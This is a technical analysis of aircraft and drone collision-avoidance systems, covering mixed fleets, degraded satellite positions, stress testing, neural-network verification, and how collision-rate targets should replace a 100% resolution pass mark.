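In modelling, TCAS reduces collision risk by a factor of 62 if both crews respond to its advisories and by a factor of 8 if only one aircraft has it. If one of the two crews ignores its advisory in 10% of encounters, and those encounters are as risky as ones with a single equipped aircraft, the remaining risk is 0.9/62 + 0.1/8 = 0.027 of the risk without TCAS. The overall factor therefore falls from 62 to 37. A crew that manoeuvres the wrong way would lower it further.

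### Fleets that fly different policies

Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, simulated two delivery companies sharing the airspace over Frisco, Texas. Each company flew ten drones per episode on two of the four fixed routes, which met at two merging points and one intersection. A policy could only speed a drone up, slow it down or hold its speed. Any approach within 100 m counted as an NMAC and removed both drones from the simulation.

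Each company used either a neural network or a set of rules. When both used networks, each network trained on its own company's data, but the two trained at the same time in the same traffic. In some tests the companies had identical drones. In others, company B's drones were slower and detected traffic at 750 m instead of 1,000 m. Sharifi and colleagues ran 300 episodes after training:

| Company A and company B | Drones | NMACs per episode | Drones that completed their mission |
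|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and rules | Different | 0.77 | 92.65% |
| Network and network | Different | 0.22 | 97.75% |
| Network and rules | Different | 0.006 | 99.9% |
| Rules and rules | Identical | 0.53 | 97.1% |
| Network and network | Identical | 0.30 | 98.95% |
| Network and rules | Identical | 0.14 | 99.5% |

The networks did better with a rule-based partner than with each other, probably because the rules stay fixed during training, while two networks that learn together each keep changing the traffic the other faces.

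The figures for identical drones are inconsistent. With 0.30 NMACs per episode, about 0.6 drones should drop out, but a success rate of 98.95% means that only 0.21 did. For the other network pairing, the text places most of the remaining NMACs at the merging points, but the results table puts all of them at the intersection.

With different drones, the two networks' missions took 7.2 and 8.9 minutes on average, so each episode contained about 2.7 flight hours. A rate of 0.22 NMACs per episode is then about 0.08 per flight hour. The routes were designed to create bottlenecks, so this rate is a poor guide to ordinary traffic, but it shows that a system with a 97.75% success rate can still have a high NMAC rate per flight hour.

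About three quarters of the remaining NMACs in that pairing involved one drone from each company. With identical drones, 0.26 out of 0.30 did. The layout could explain some of this, since each merging point joins a route from company A to one from company B, but drones from different companies might also coordinate worse than drones from the same company.

In all of these tests, each network was evaluated with the same policy it had trained with. A stricter test would pair company A's network, without retraining, with a network that had trained alongside a third company's. In the language-model study, the model trained by reinforcement learning became less robust when the other drones followed different policies, so the success rates could well fall in such a test.

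The number of pairings to test grows quickly with the number of companies. Ten companies make 45 pairings of different policies, plus ten in which a policy meets itself. Each time one company retrains its network, ten of these 55 results go out of date. Companies may have commercial reasons to retrain. When both fleets flew identical drones, the fleet with the network took about 9% longer per mission than the rule-based fleet around it, so its owner might prefer a network that gives way less often.

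An intruder may also follow its own plan and ignore the ownship. In *The Effects of Limited Intent Information Availability on Self-Separation in Mixed Operations*, Lewis, Phojanamongkolkij and Wing simulated airliners that kept themselves separated from conventional traffic. The conventional aircraft avoided storms and each other but ignored the self-separating aircraft, which always had to give way. When the conventional aircraft broadcast only their current position and velocity, the self-separating aircraft had 1,122 conflicts with them and lost separation 21 times, a resolution rate of 98.1%.

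The conventional aircraft then also broadcast their next four planned turns or altitude changes, one at a time. With three seconds between messages, there were no losses in 605 conflicts. With 20 seconds between messages, there were 29 losses in 826 conflicts, a higher rate than with no plans at all. At that interval, a full set of four took 80 seconds to arrive, so some of it could be out of date by then. Lewis and colleagues considered the losses too rare for significant conclusions, although 21 losses against none would be hard to explain by chance if the conflicts were independent. They thought the main cause was that the conventional aircraft changed course or altitude without regard to the self-separating ones.

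### False or degraded position data

Buildings can reflect or block satellite signals and cause position errors of tens of metres. A jammer drowns the signals out, and a spoofer replaces them with false ones. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, tested how such errors affect a network that had trained only on accurate data. About 65 drones flew in each episode, and an NMAC was again an approach within 100 m. The network received:

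o = (1 − R) × s + R × ξ

Here *s* is the true state of the traffic and ξ is a false state, with position off by up to 60 m in each horizontal direction and speed by up to 2 m/s. R sets the severity, so at R = 0.5 the position error is at most 30 m in each direction. The simulated attacker always chose the errors that best hid the danger, making intruders look further away and less likely to converge.

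Zongo and Wei compared two runtime safeguards. Both calculate the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the reported positions. The action filter checks the network's speed change against a formula for distance and closing speed one second ahead, and replaces the change if the margin would shrink too fast. The observation filter gives the network the worst-case situation as input instead of the reported one, and doesn't override its output. At the setting used below, this makes two drones appear up to 84 m closer together.

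| Severity R | Largest error in each direction | NMACs per episode without a filter | NMACs per episode with the observation filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 15 m | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 30 m | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 45 m | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 60 m | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Averaged over all severity levels, the observation filter cut NMACs from 0.24 to 0.02 per episode. The action filter made almost no difference. Zongo and Wei argue that the network had learned to resolve conflicts through sequences of many steps, and that a rule with a one-second lookahead interrupts those sequences.

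With accurate data, the observation filter appeared to make matters worse. Each setting had 100 episodes, so the increase is from two NMACs to eight, which could still be chance. If it is real, the filter's value depends on how often navigation fails. Let *g* be the share of episodes with degradation at R = 0.5. The filter reduces NMACs overall only if:

0.08 × (1 − g) + 0.01 × g < 0.02 × (1 − g) + 0.31 × g

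This holds when *g* is above about 17%. Where satellite navigation is usually good, the company would do better to turn on the filter only when the receiver detects a problem, although a careful spoofer may avoid detection.

The filter also depends on the error limits it assumes. When Zongo and Wei set it for errors much smaller than the real ones, NMACs stayed high. They assumed throughout that each drone's heading was correct, and they note that an attacker who could falsify headings might defeat the filter by making a head-on encounter look like a crossing.

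### The effect on a bound

Let *q* be the share of dangerous encounters that involve unmodelled behaviour. Let *u* be the resolver's failure probability in those encounters and *f* its failure probability in all the others. Then:

overall failure rate = q × u + (1 − q) × f ≥ q × u

More training and testing on modelled encounters can reduce *f*, but the overall rate can't fall below q × u.

In the running example, the resolver may fail in at most 10⁻⁴ of dangerous encounters. If it fails in half of those with unmodelled behaviour, *q* can be no more than 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one encounter in 5,000, and the resolver must then be perfect in all the others. If *q* is 1%, the collision rate is at least:

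10⁻⁴ × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour

That is 50 times the target. At 4%, a resolver that never failed in simulation would fail in 2% of real encounters, so it would be no safer than the 98% resolver.

A smaller share still makes testing harder. If *q* is 10⁻⁴ and *u* is 0.5, unmodelled behaviour uses up half the permitted failures, so the developer needs about 60,000 simulated encounters without a failure instead of 30,000.

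Unmodelled behaviour can also make a harmless encounter dangerous. The running example has 0.1 harmless encounters per flight hour. Suppose the intruder swerves towards the ownship in one in a million of them, and the resolver fails to avoid an NMAC in half of those cases. This adds 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁹ collisions per flight hour, five times the target.

### Estimating how common such behaviour is

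Analysts can estimate *q* for ignored and contradicted advisories from the reports that TCAS and ACAS X broadcast with every resolution advisory. They would compare each report with the aircraft's radar track and count the crews who did nothing or moved the wrong way. If 30 crews out of 3,000 moved the wrong way, the estimate would be 1%, with a 95% upper bound of 1.4%. Showing that the share is below 2 × 10⁻⁴ would take 15,000 independent advisories with no such case.

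Such a count may overstate or understate how often crews respond wrongly in truly dangerous encounters. TCAS issues many unnecessary advisories in busy airspace, and a crew who can see the other aircraft may have a good reason not to respond. The errors may also cluster. An overall share of 1% could mean that every crew errs once in a hundred times, or that one airline with 2% of the traffic trains its crews in a way that makes them err half the time. In the second case, *q* would be far higher on that airline's routes.

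The share of encounters with such intruders may also be large. American crews rarely responded to TCAS advisories when Kochenderfer and colleagues' radar data were recorded, so a model in which every crew responds after a short delay would have been wrong about most of those encounters.

For the remaining kinds, engineers could use flight registrations to estimate how often a company's drones will meet each of its competitors' drones, and receiver logs to estimate how often satellite positions degrade. They can simulate any behaviour they have identified to estimate *u*. For behaviour nobody has thought of, the cautious assumption is that the resolver always fails, which lowers the permitted *q* to 10⁻⁴.

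None of this works for an adversary who adapts. How often pilots make errors doesn't depend on which encounters a resolver handles badly, but an attacker can look for those encounters and repeat them. A resolver that fails in one encounter in a million may fail every time against an attacker who has found that encounter. Years without an attack are weak evidence that attacks will stay rare, because attempts could become common as soon as a method is known. After the developer fixes one weakness, the attacker can look for another, and the old count no longer applies.

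The running example's target allows a delivery company that flies 10 million hours a year one collision per century. Even one deliberate attack a year that caused a collision would raise the company's rate to 100 times the target. A collision rate derived from test encounters therefore has to be reported as excluding deliberate attacks, and the company needs a separate security argument for those.

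### Searching for the most likely failure

Engineers can look for dangerous intruder behaviour with adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. Finding just any failure is too easy, because an intruder that swerves at the last moment can nearly always cause one. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X.

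The method uses reinforcement learning against the system under test. At each step, the search algorithm chooses the disturbances, such as sensor errors, pilot delays and intruder manoeuvres. If the run ends in an NMAC, its score is:

log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T)

Each p(x) is the probability of the disturbance at that step, and T is the number of steps. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely path to an NMAC gets the highest score. For example, a path that requires a one-in-1,000 pilot delay and a one-in-ten sensor error has a probability of 1 in 10,000. A path that requires ten ordinary events, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 1 in 1,000, so it scores higher.

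The simulator used for ACAS X was too complicated for the algorithm to control every variable. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the algorithm instead chose the simulator's random seeds, and that a run without an NMAC received an infinite penalty. This approach treats the collision avoidance software as a black box, so it would work equally well with a neural network.

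Lee and colleagues searched two- and three-aircraft encounters for the most likely NMACs. They also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side to look for encounters in which only ACAS X failed. They reported their findings to the ACAS X developers, who could use them to improve the design and assess its risks during development.

Such a search produces a list of scenarios, not a failure rate. Corso and colleagues treat finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks. The failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of all paths that end in an NMAC, and the search finds only one or a few of them. If the most likely path has a probability of 10⁻⁹, the total could be close to 10⁻⁹, or about 10⁻⁴ if 100,000 paths are about as likely.

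A search that finds no failure doesn't give a failure rate either. The 3/n bound requires independent encounters drawn from the encounter model, but the search algorithm chooses each run based on earlier ones. It may also search only one kind of encounter and miss a failure in another. Lee and colleagues' algorithm is guaranteed to find the best path only as the number of runs approaches infinity.

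The search can also find only failures that the simulator can produce. If the pilot model contains only crews who follow advisories after some delay, no choice of random seed will produce the Tupolev crew's descent. An engineer has to add crews who obey a controller over TCAS before the search can find the encounter geometries in which doing so leads to a collision.

### Three replies and their costs

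**Widening the model** means adding disobedient crews, other companies' policies and false positions to the simulator. Developers can then train the resolver on them and measure how often it fails. Each addition needs a probability, which may be little more than a guess, and can make the system much larger. Katz and colleagues stress that the ACAS X table must describe a situation with few variables, and one more variable with ten possible values would make it ten times as big. A resolver that expects erratic intruders will probably also manoeuvre more often. Katz and colleagues warn that unnecessary alerts make pilots distrust a system, so widening the model could increase the share of crews who ignore the resolver.

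**Assuming the worst case within physical limits** removes the need for probabilities. The resolver keeps clear of every position the intruder could reach, and engineers can sometimes prove that it will succeed. However, this rules out a lot of airspace. The drones in Zongo and Wei's simulation can fly at up to 36 m/s, so after 30 seconds one could be anywhere within 1,080 m. A circle of that radius has about 117 times the area of one with a radius of 100 m, the NMAC distance in both drone studies. In dense traffic, there may be no manoeuvre that avoids every such circle. The assumption also fails if the limits are wrong, for instance if an attacker flies a faster aircraft.

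**Restricting who may fly** lowers *q* directly. An authority could admit only aircraft that broadcast accurate positions and use approved policies. If this reduced unmodelled behaviour from 1% of dangerous encounters to 0.01%, the minimum collision rate in the running example would fall from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which is half the target. International rules already work partly this way by requiring TCAS, but only on aircraft with more than 19 seats or weighing over 5,700 kg.

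Other airspace users would bear much of the cost of requiring equipment for entry. Gliders and ultralights often have no transponder, and their owners would have to buy one or stay away. Lewis and colleagues point out that conventional operators would also have to pay for equipment that broadcasts their planned turns, though self-separating aircraft would be the main beneficiaries. They therefore suggest that a ground network could supply the same information. Entry rules also do little about someone who ignores them. Nor do they do much about authorised crews with conflicting training, as at Überlingen, where both aircraft had permission to be there and carried the required equipment.

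## Whether a 100% resolution target can be met

A developer who claims a 100% resolution rate may mean one of three things. The most modest is that the resolver had no failures in a particular set of test encounters. Such a test supports only an upper bound on the failure rate, about 3/n after n independent successes.

A conditional guarantee means that no failure is possible while certain assumptions hold, such as that the intruder flies level. It requires a mathematical proof that covers every situation the assumptions allow, and evidence that real aircraft and equipment satisfy those assumptions.

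An operational guarantee would mean that no failure would ever occur in service. The developer would have to show that no sensor fault, late detection or erratic intruder will ever violate the assumptions of the proof. No evidence could show this, and in some conflicts even a perfect resolver would have no manoeuvre that works.

### Conflicts that no manoeuvre resolves

Suppose two jets fly towards each other at the same height, each at 480 knots, and only the ownship manoeuvres. They close at about 1,620 ft per second. To avoid an NMAC, the ownship has to gain or lose 100 ft before the horizontal distance falls to 500 ft. If it reaches its full climb rate along the way, the time it needs is:

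T = d + v/(2a) + h/v

Here d is the delay before the aircraft responds, v is the climb rate, a is the vertical acceleration and h is the height to gain. TCAS allows 5 seconds for the delay. With a climb of 1,500 ft per minute (25 ft per second) and an assumed acceleration of 8.33 ft per second squared, about a quarter of gravity:

T = 5 + 1.5 + 4 = 10.5 seconds

The jets cover about 17,000 ft in that time. If the ownship first detects the intruder less than 17,500 ft (2.9 nautical miles) away, neither a standard climb nor a standard descent will prevent an NMAC. Climbing at 2,500 ft per minute saves only 0.6 seconds, because the aircraft is still accelerating when it has gained 100 ft. An automatic response with no delay would cut the time to 5.5 seconds, but detection closer than about 9,400 ft would still be too late.

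The optimised policy of ACAS X includes situations where no advisory can prevent a collision. In their 2025 review, Katz and colleagues plot a simplified version with three actions: climb, descend and no advisory. The plot has a notch shortly before a collision where the best action is no advisory, because neither a climb nor a descent would be enough to avoid the collision and the calculation gives any advisory a small penalty. Even a network that copied this policy perfectly would not prevent these collisions.

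Turning has similar limits. Erzberger and Heere, in *Algorithm and Operational Concept for Resolving Short-Range Conflicts*, describe how TSAFE, the backup program in NASA's automated airspace concept, would choose turns. An aircraft's turn radius is:

R = V² / (g tan φ)

V is the airspeed, g is the acceleration of gravity and φ is the bank angle. At 480 knots, the turn radius is about 12.5 nautical miles at a bank of 15° and 5.8 at 30°. When a conflict is less than two minutes away, the turn may use up much of the remaining distance.

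In one example, two aircraft whose paths cross at right angles would pass 2 nautical miles apart in about 1.8 minutes if neither turned. A 35° right turn takes the ownship behind the intruder and gives the required 5 miles of separation. A left turn of about 20° causes a collision. Turning further left increases the separation at first, but a turn of about 80° causes another collision. A resolver that chose the wrong angle could therefore turn a 2-mile miss into a collision.

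Erzberger and Heere's algorithm first tries turning one aircraft at a 15° bank, then at 30°, and then tries a joint turn. If none of these keeps the required separation, it selects the joint turn that keeps the aircraft farthest apart at their closest point. This may be the best possible response, but it would count as a failure in a test that counts losses of separation.

Equipment faults prevent the resolver from detecting some conflicts and from locating others accurately. According to Katz and colleagues' review, TCAS withholds its resolution advisory when an intruder's track is highly uncertain. A filter like Zongo and Wei's helps only with errors within its assumed limits.

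### The cost of alerting earlier

Earlier alerts would leave fewer conflicts unresolvable, but predictions are less accurate further ahead. With the random intruder accelerations from the earlier example, the predicted height has a standard deviation of about 55 ft at 10 seconds ahead and about 440 ft at 40 seconds ahead. A climb that begins at 40 seconds may take the ownship to the height the intruder is about to reach.

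The ACAS X policy has a second notch because, when two level aircraft are at nearly the same height and still have time, the best action is to wait until it becomes clear whether the intruder will end up above or below.

Alerting earlier also means alerting in more encounters that would have ended safely. Suppose the 98% resolver in the running example alerts earlier and halves its unresolved NMACs, from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, but also orders an extra manoeuvre in a tenth of the harmless encounters, or once every 100 flight hours. If more than one in 10,000 of these extra manoeuvres induces an NMAC, the total NMAC rate rises.

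Extra alerts become harder to justify as the resolver improves. At a 99.99% resolution rate, there are 10⁻⁸ unresolved NMACs per hour, so halving them prevents 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The same number of extra manoeuvres would do more harm than good if just one in 2 million induced an NMAC. Frequent unnecessary alerts can also make pilots slower to respond, which enlarges the region where no manoeuvre works. A developer who tries to eliminate the last few failures by alerting more often may therefore increase the number of collisions.

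### Proving that a network avoids collisions

No one can guarantee 100% resolution in operation, but researchers have proved it under strict assumptions for small neural networks that replace the large tables of ACAS X. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a 2.4 MB network trained to reproduce the scores in a table for drones that took up over 2 GB, too much for certified aircraft computers. The network gave the same turn advisories as the table in 90% to 94% of cases, and it did better on most measures in millions of simulated encounters. But simulation can't check every situation in which the two differ.

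Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, set out to cover all situations at once. They built the open-source VerticalCAS, which Stefani and colleagues later used in their coverage study, and HorizontalCAS, which issues turns instead. For VerticalCAS, the proof works as follows:

1. Divide the possible situations into 653,600 small cells. Each covers a narrow range of height differences, ownship vertical rates and times until horizontal separation is lost.
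2. For each cell, find every advisory that the network could give anywhere inside it. A program called Reluval carries upper and lower limits on the values through the network, layer by layer. If one advisory always scores below another, the network can't issue it in that cell.
3. Start with every cell at 40 seconds. For each advisory possible in a cell, calculate all the situations that could follow one second later, and mark every cell that contains any of them.
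4. Repeat the third step from the marked cells. If the marked set stops changing and never includes an NMAC, no NMAC is possible.

The calculation in the third step uses upper and lower limits. If h is the intruder's height relative to the ownship, v is the ownship's vertical speed and a is its vertical acceleration, the new height difference h′ after one second satisfies:

h_min − v_max − ½a_max ≤ h′ ≤ h_max − v_min − ½a_min

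This range combines the extremes of each quantity, so it includes some situations that can't occur. If it contains no NMAC, the real system can't have one either. If it does contain one, the proof is inconclusive, because the real system may still be safe.

The proof succeeded when Julian and Kochenderfer assumed that the pilot always accelerates at a fixed rate, 12.2 ft per second squared for an ordinary climb or descent advisory. They then allowed the acceleration to vary by a growing amount in either direction:

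| Allowed variation (ft per second squared) | Smallest possible height difference when horizontal separation is lost | NMAC ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 ft | Yes |
| 2 | 215 ft | Yes |
| 4 | 113 ft | Yes |
| 5 | 101 ft | Yes |
| 6 | 12 ft | No |

The intruder flies level throughout, so the proof doesn't apply to an intruder that climbs or descends, as the Tupolev did at Überlingen.

Julian and Kochenderfer also allowed pilots to respond up to three seconds late, and many NMACs became possible. If a late climb carried the ownship above the intruder, the network could reverse its advisory, and the pilot's next late response would be wrong too. They added a rule that blocks a second reversal, and the proof succeeded again.

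HorizontalCAS was harder to prove safe. Julian and Kochenderfer proved a separation of at least 1,046 ft with the ownship's speed fixed at 200 ft per second, the intruder's at 185, and no variation in turn rates. The proof failed when turn rates varied slightly. They retrained the networks with a smaller penalty for alerts, and the new version was provably safe with a variation of 0.2° per second, but it alerted more often. The model used to train it, however, lets intruders turn at up to 1° per second.

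The proof failed with position errors of up to 5% of the distance to the intruder, because in many cells the network could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn. It also failed when both aircraft flew at the same speed. In general, this method can't guarantee safety against an intruder at least as manoeuvrable as the ownship, because the intruder could chase the ownship into an NMAC. A guarantee against every possible intruder is therefore impossible, even with perfect sensors.

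The HorizontalCAS proof also depends on where the intruder first appears. Julian and Kochenderfer tested how close an unnoticed intruder could get before the system had to act. Their formula for the excluded area implies that the guarantee held when an intruder straight ahead first appeared at about 11,600 ft or more, but failed when they reduced that distance to about 10,000 ft. A late detection can therefore put an encounter outside the guarantee before the network makes a decision.

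### From a yes-or-no proof to a probability

A yes-or-no proof gives an extremely unlikely sequence of events the same weight as a common one. If a pilot has a 20% chance of accelerating the wrong way in each second, the chance of ten wrong seconds in a row is about one in 10 million. But if that sequence leads to an NMAC, the answer is still "unsafe".

Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, therefore calculated an upper limit on the probability of an NMAC. They kept the cells and the checks on possible advisories, but gave each acceleration a probability. The intruder is equally likely to accelerate upwards, accelerate downwards or keep its vertical speed. The ownship follows its advisory one second late and accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time. The limit for cell *c* is:

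P(c) = max Σ pᵢ × P(cᵢ)

The maximum is over all advisories the network could give in the cell. Outcome *i* has probability pᵢ, and cᵢ is the most dangerous cell that outcome could lead to. NMAC cells have a probability of 1, and the computer works backwards from them.

The limit is useful only if the cells are small enough. In a simplified test with the intruder descending at a fixed rate, the first calculation gave an uninformative limit of 1. Splitting the cells in which possible outcomes differed sharply lowered the limit to 0.0268. Both calculations used the same network and aircraft model, so the reduction came entirely from the finer cells.

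For the full VerticalCAS system, the probability of an NMAC was below 0.0473 when both aircraft started in level flight, and below 0.0605 for any starting situation at 40 seconds. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. The second limit corresponds to a resolution rate of at least 93.95%, which is lower than the simulated success rates of several learned resolvers. But it holds for the worst starting situation, while a simulated rate is an average over the tested encounters. It also requires no encounter model for the starting situations, though it depends on the assumed accelerations.

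The limit is far too weak to meet the running example's target. It applies to encounters in which the aircraft will pass within 500 ft horizontally, whatever their height difference. Suppose there are ten of these for every one that would become an NMAC without a resolver, or 10⁻³ per flight hour. The bound on collisions is then:

10⁻³ × 0.0605 × 0.1 ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour

That is 6,000 times the target. Most starting situations have a much lower limit than the worst one, so an average would be lower. But averaging requires knowing how common each situation is, so an encounter model would again be needed.

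Attempting the proof was useful in itself. Early in the work, the method easily detected an error in how the team had generated the networks, which they might otherwise have missed.

### Safety nets

Another way to reach 100% is to store the correct answer wherever the network gets it wrong. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues did this for both systems in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (August 2026). They trained networks to copy the reference tables, then checked them at every grid point (each combination of input values in the tables). Wherever a network was wrong, they stored the correct advisory in a small lookup table. In flight, the software would check the lookup table first and use the network only if it found no entry.

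The networks were right at 99.65% of grid points for the horizontal system and 97.77% for the vertical one. At these rates, the lookup tables need roughly 7,500 and 810,000 entries. The combined systems take up about 5 MB and 234 MB, small enough for current aircraft computers, and agree with the reference tables at every grid point.

This is 100% agreement with a table, which is different from resolving 100% of conflicts. If the reference table has no advisory because no manoeuvre would work, the safety net gives none either. It also reproduces any error in the model used to build the table.

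Real encounters also fall between grid points. The software rounds each one to the nearest grid point, whereas the original systems interpolate between points. The horizontal table has 41 bearings for the full circle, which are 9° apart if evenly spaced. For an intruder 10,000 ft away, rounding the bearing can shift its position sideways by nearly 800 ft, more than the NMAC radius. Christensen and colleagues leave a guarantee for the space between grid points to future work. An earlier safety net covered whole regions instead of single points, but only at fixed speeds and with no time left until vertical separation was lost.

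Their tables are also much smaller than those of a full system. The horizontal table fixes both aircraft at 200 ft per second, while the standard for the drone version of ACAS X covers speeds up to 600 knots. They estimate that the full range would require about 1.2 billion grid points for each part of the horizontal system, compared with 53,792 in the study.

Christensen and colleagues argue that checking every grid point satisfies several of EASA's proposed requirements for machine learning. Under one of them, developers must show how much worse a network may perform on new data than on its training data. There are no new grid points, so the difference is zero. The argument is sound for a network that copies a finite table, but it doesn't apply to a resolver such as Aziz and Wei's, which learned from rewards and has no table of correct answers to check against.

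A runtime safeguard can support some parts of a safety argument by enforcing agreement with a specification, blocking repeated reversals, rejecting impossible inputs and handing over control when the aircraft leaves the operational design domain. It can't create a manoeuvre where none exists or make an intruder stay within the assumed limits.

In the running example, the resolver succeeds in 98% of dangerous encounters and the requirement is 99.99%, so a safeguard would have to correct 99.5% of the resolver's failures. If 1% of those failures were unresolvable from the start, even a perfect safeguard would leave 0.02% of dangerous encounters unresolved, twice the permitted 0.01%.

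### A 100% target for resolvable conflicts

A regulator could instead require the system to resolve every resolvable conflict within a stated domain. This is fairer, and a developer might prove that a system meets the requirement, but whether it does depends on the definition of "resolvable". Suppose a resolver fails in 200 of 10,000 dangerous test encounters. If its developer classifies all 200 as unresolvable, the resolution rate rises from 98% to 100% because only the other 9,800 count, but the expected collision rate remains 2 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

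The temptation is realistic, because some exclusions are legitimate, such as the Cessna Caravan resolver's encounters that began too close to the intruder. To prevent abuse, the regulator would need three rules:

- A separate program decides whether a conflict is resolvable by checking the permitted manoeuvres, using stated limits on response time, aircraft performance and intruder behaviour. The resolver's own result plays no part.
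- The decision applies to the moment when the resolver should first have detected the conflict. Otherwise, a slow resolver could wait until a conflict became unresolvable and then have it excluded.
- If the resolver's own earlier manoeuvre created the unresolvable conflict, it counts as a failure.

The excluded conflicts still happen, so someone has to count them per flight hour and assign them to another layer. If they make up 1% of dangerous encounters in the running example, they occur 10⁻⁶ times per flight hour. Without another layer, they would cause 10⁻⁷ collisions per flight hour, 100 times the target, even if the resolver resolved every other conflict. The other layer would have to resolve at least 99% of them to bring the total down to the target.

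Which layer should handle an excluded conflict depends on why it was excluded. A conflict detected too late for a tactical turn may still leave time for a TCAS climb. But if the aircraft detect each other only 8 seconds before they meet, TCAS can't prevent the NMAC either. Preventing it then requires better surveillance or routes that keep the aircraft further apart. Passing conflicts to TCAS also wouldn't help a developer meet a separation target, since ICAO's method excludes TCAS.

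### 100% as a design aim and as a pass mark

Resolving every conflict is a sensible design aim. Engineers who accept a quota of failures may stop investigating once they are within it, even if the remaining failures share a fixable cause. Aiming for a proof also forces them to state their assumptions and can expose faults, as it did with the repeated reversals in VerticalCAS.

A 100% pass mark favors small tests, because a resolver with a 98% success rate may well get through 50 encounters without a failure. A resolver that fails once in 100,000 encounters, ten times better than the running example requires, has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through a million, so the safer system would almost certainly fail the larger test. The pass mark also encourages developers to exclude difficult encounters and to alert too often.

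A usable replacement would divide the hourly collision target among the ways in which a collision can happen. For the running example's target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, an illustrative division is:

| Source of collisions | Share of target | Resulting limit |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in resolvable conflicts | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 20,000 dangerous encounters |
| Excluded conflicts that no other layer resolves | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 in 100,000 dangerous encounters |
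| Induced collisions | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 NMAC in 50 million harmless encounters |

The developer could support the first limit with about 60,000 independent test encounters without a failure, or with a proof that covers the same domain. The second requires data on late detections and equipment faults, plus evidence that the other layers work in those encounters. The third requires simulating about 150 million encounters with harmless traffic without an induced NMAC.

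The requirement would also have to specify the domain in measurable terms, including the minimum detection distance, the longest response delay and the limits on intruder behaviour. It would need a separate cap on unnecessary alerts, because the collision limits don't prevent them. It would also state how operators monitor these conditions in service and what they must do when one no longer holds, such as increasing separation or returning control to a human controller.
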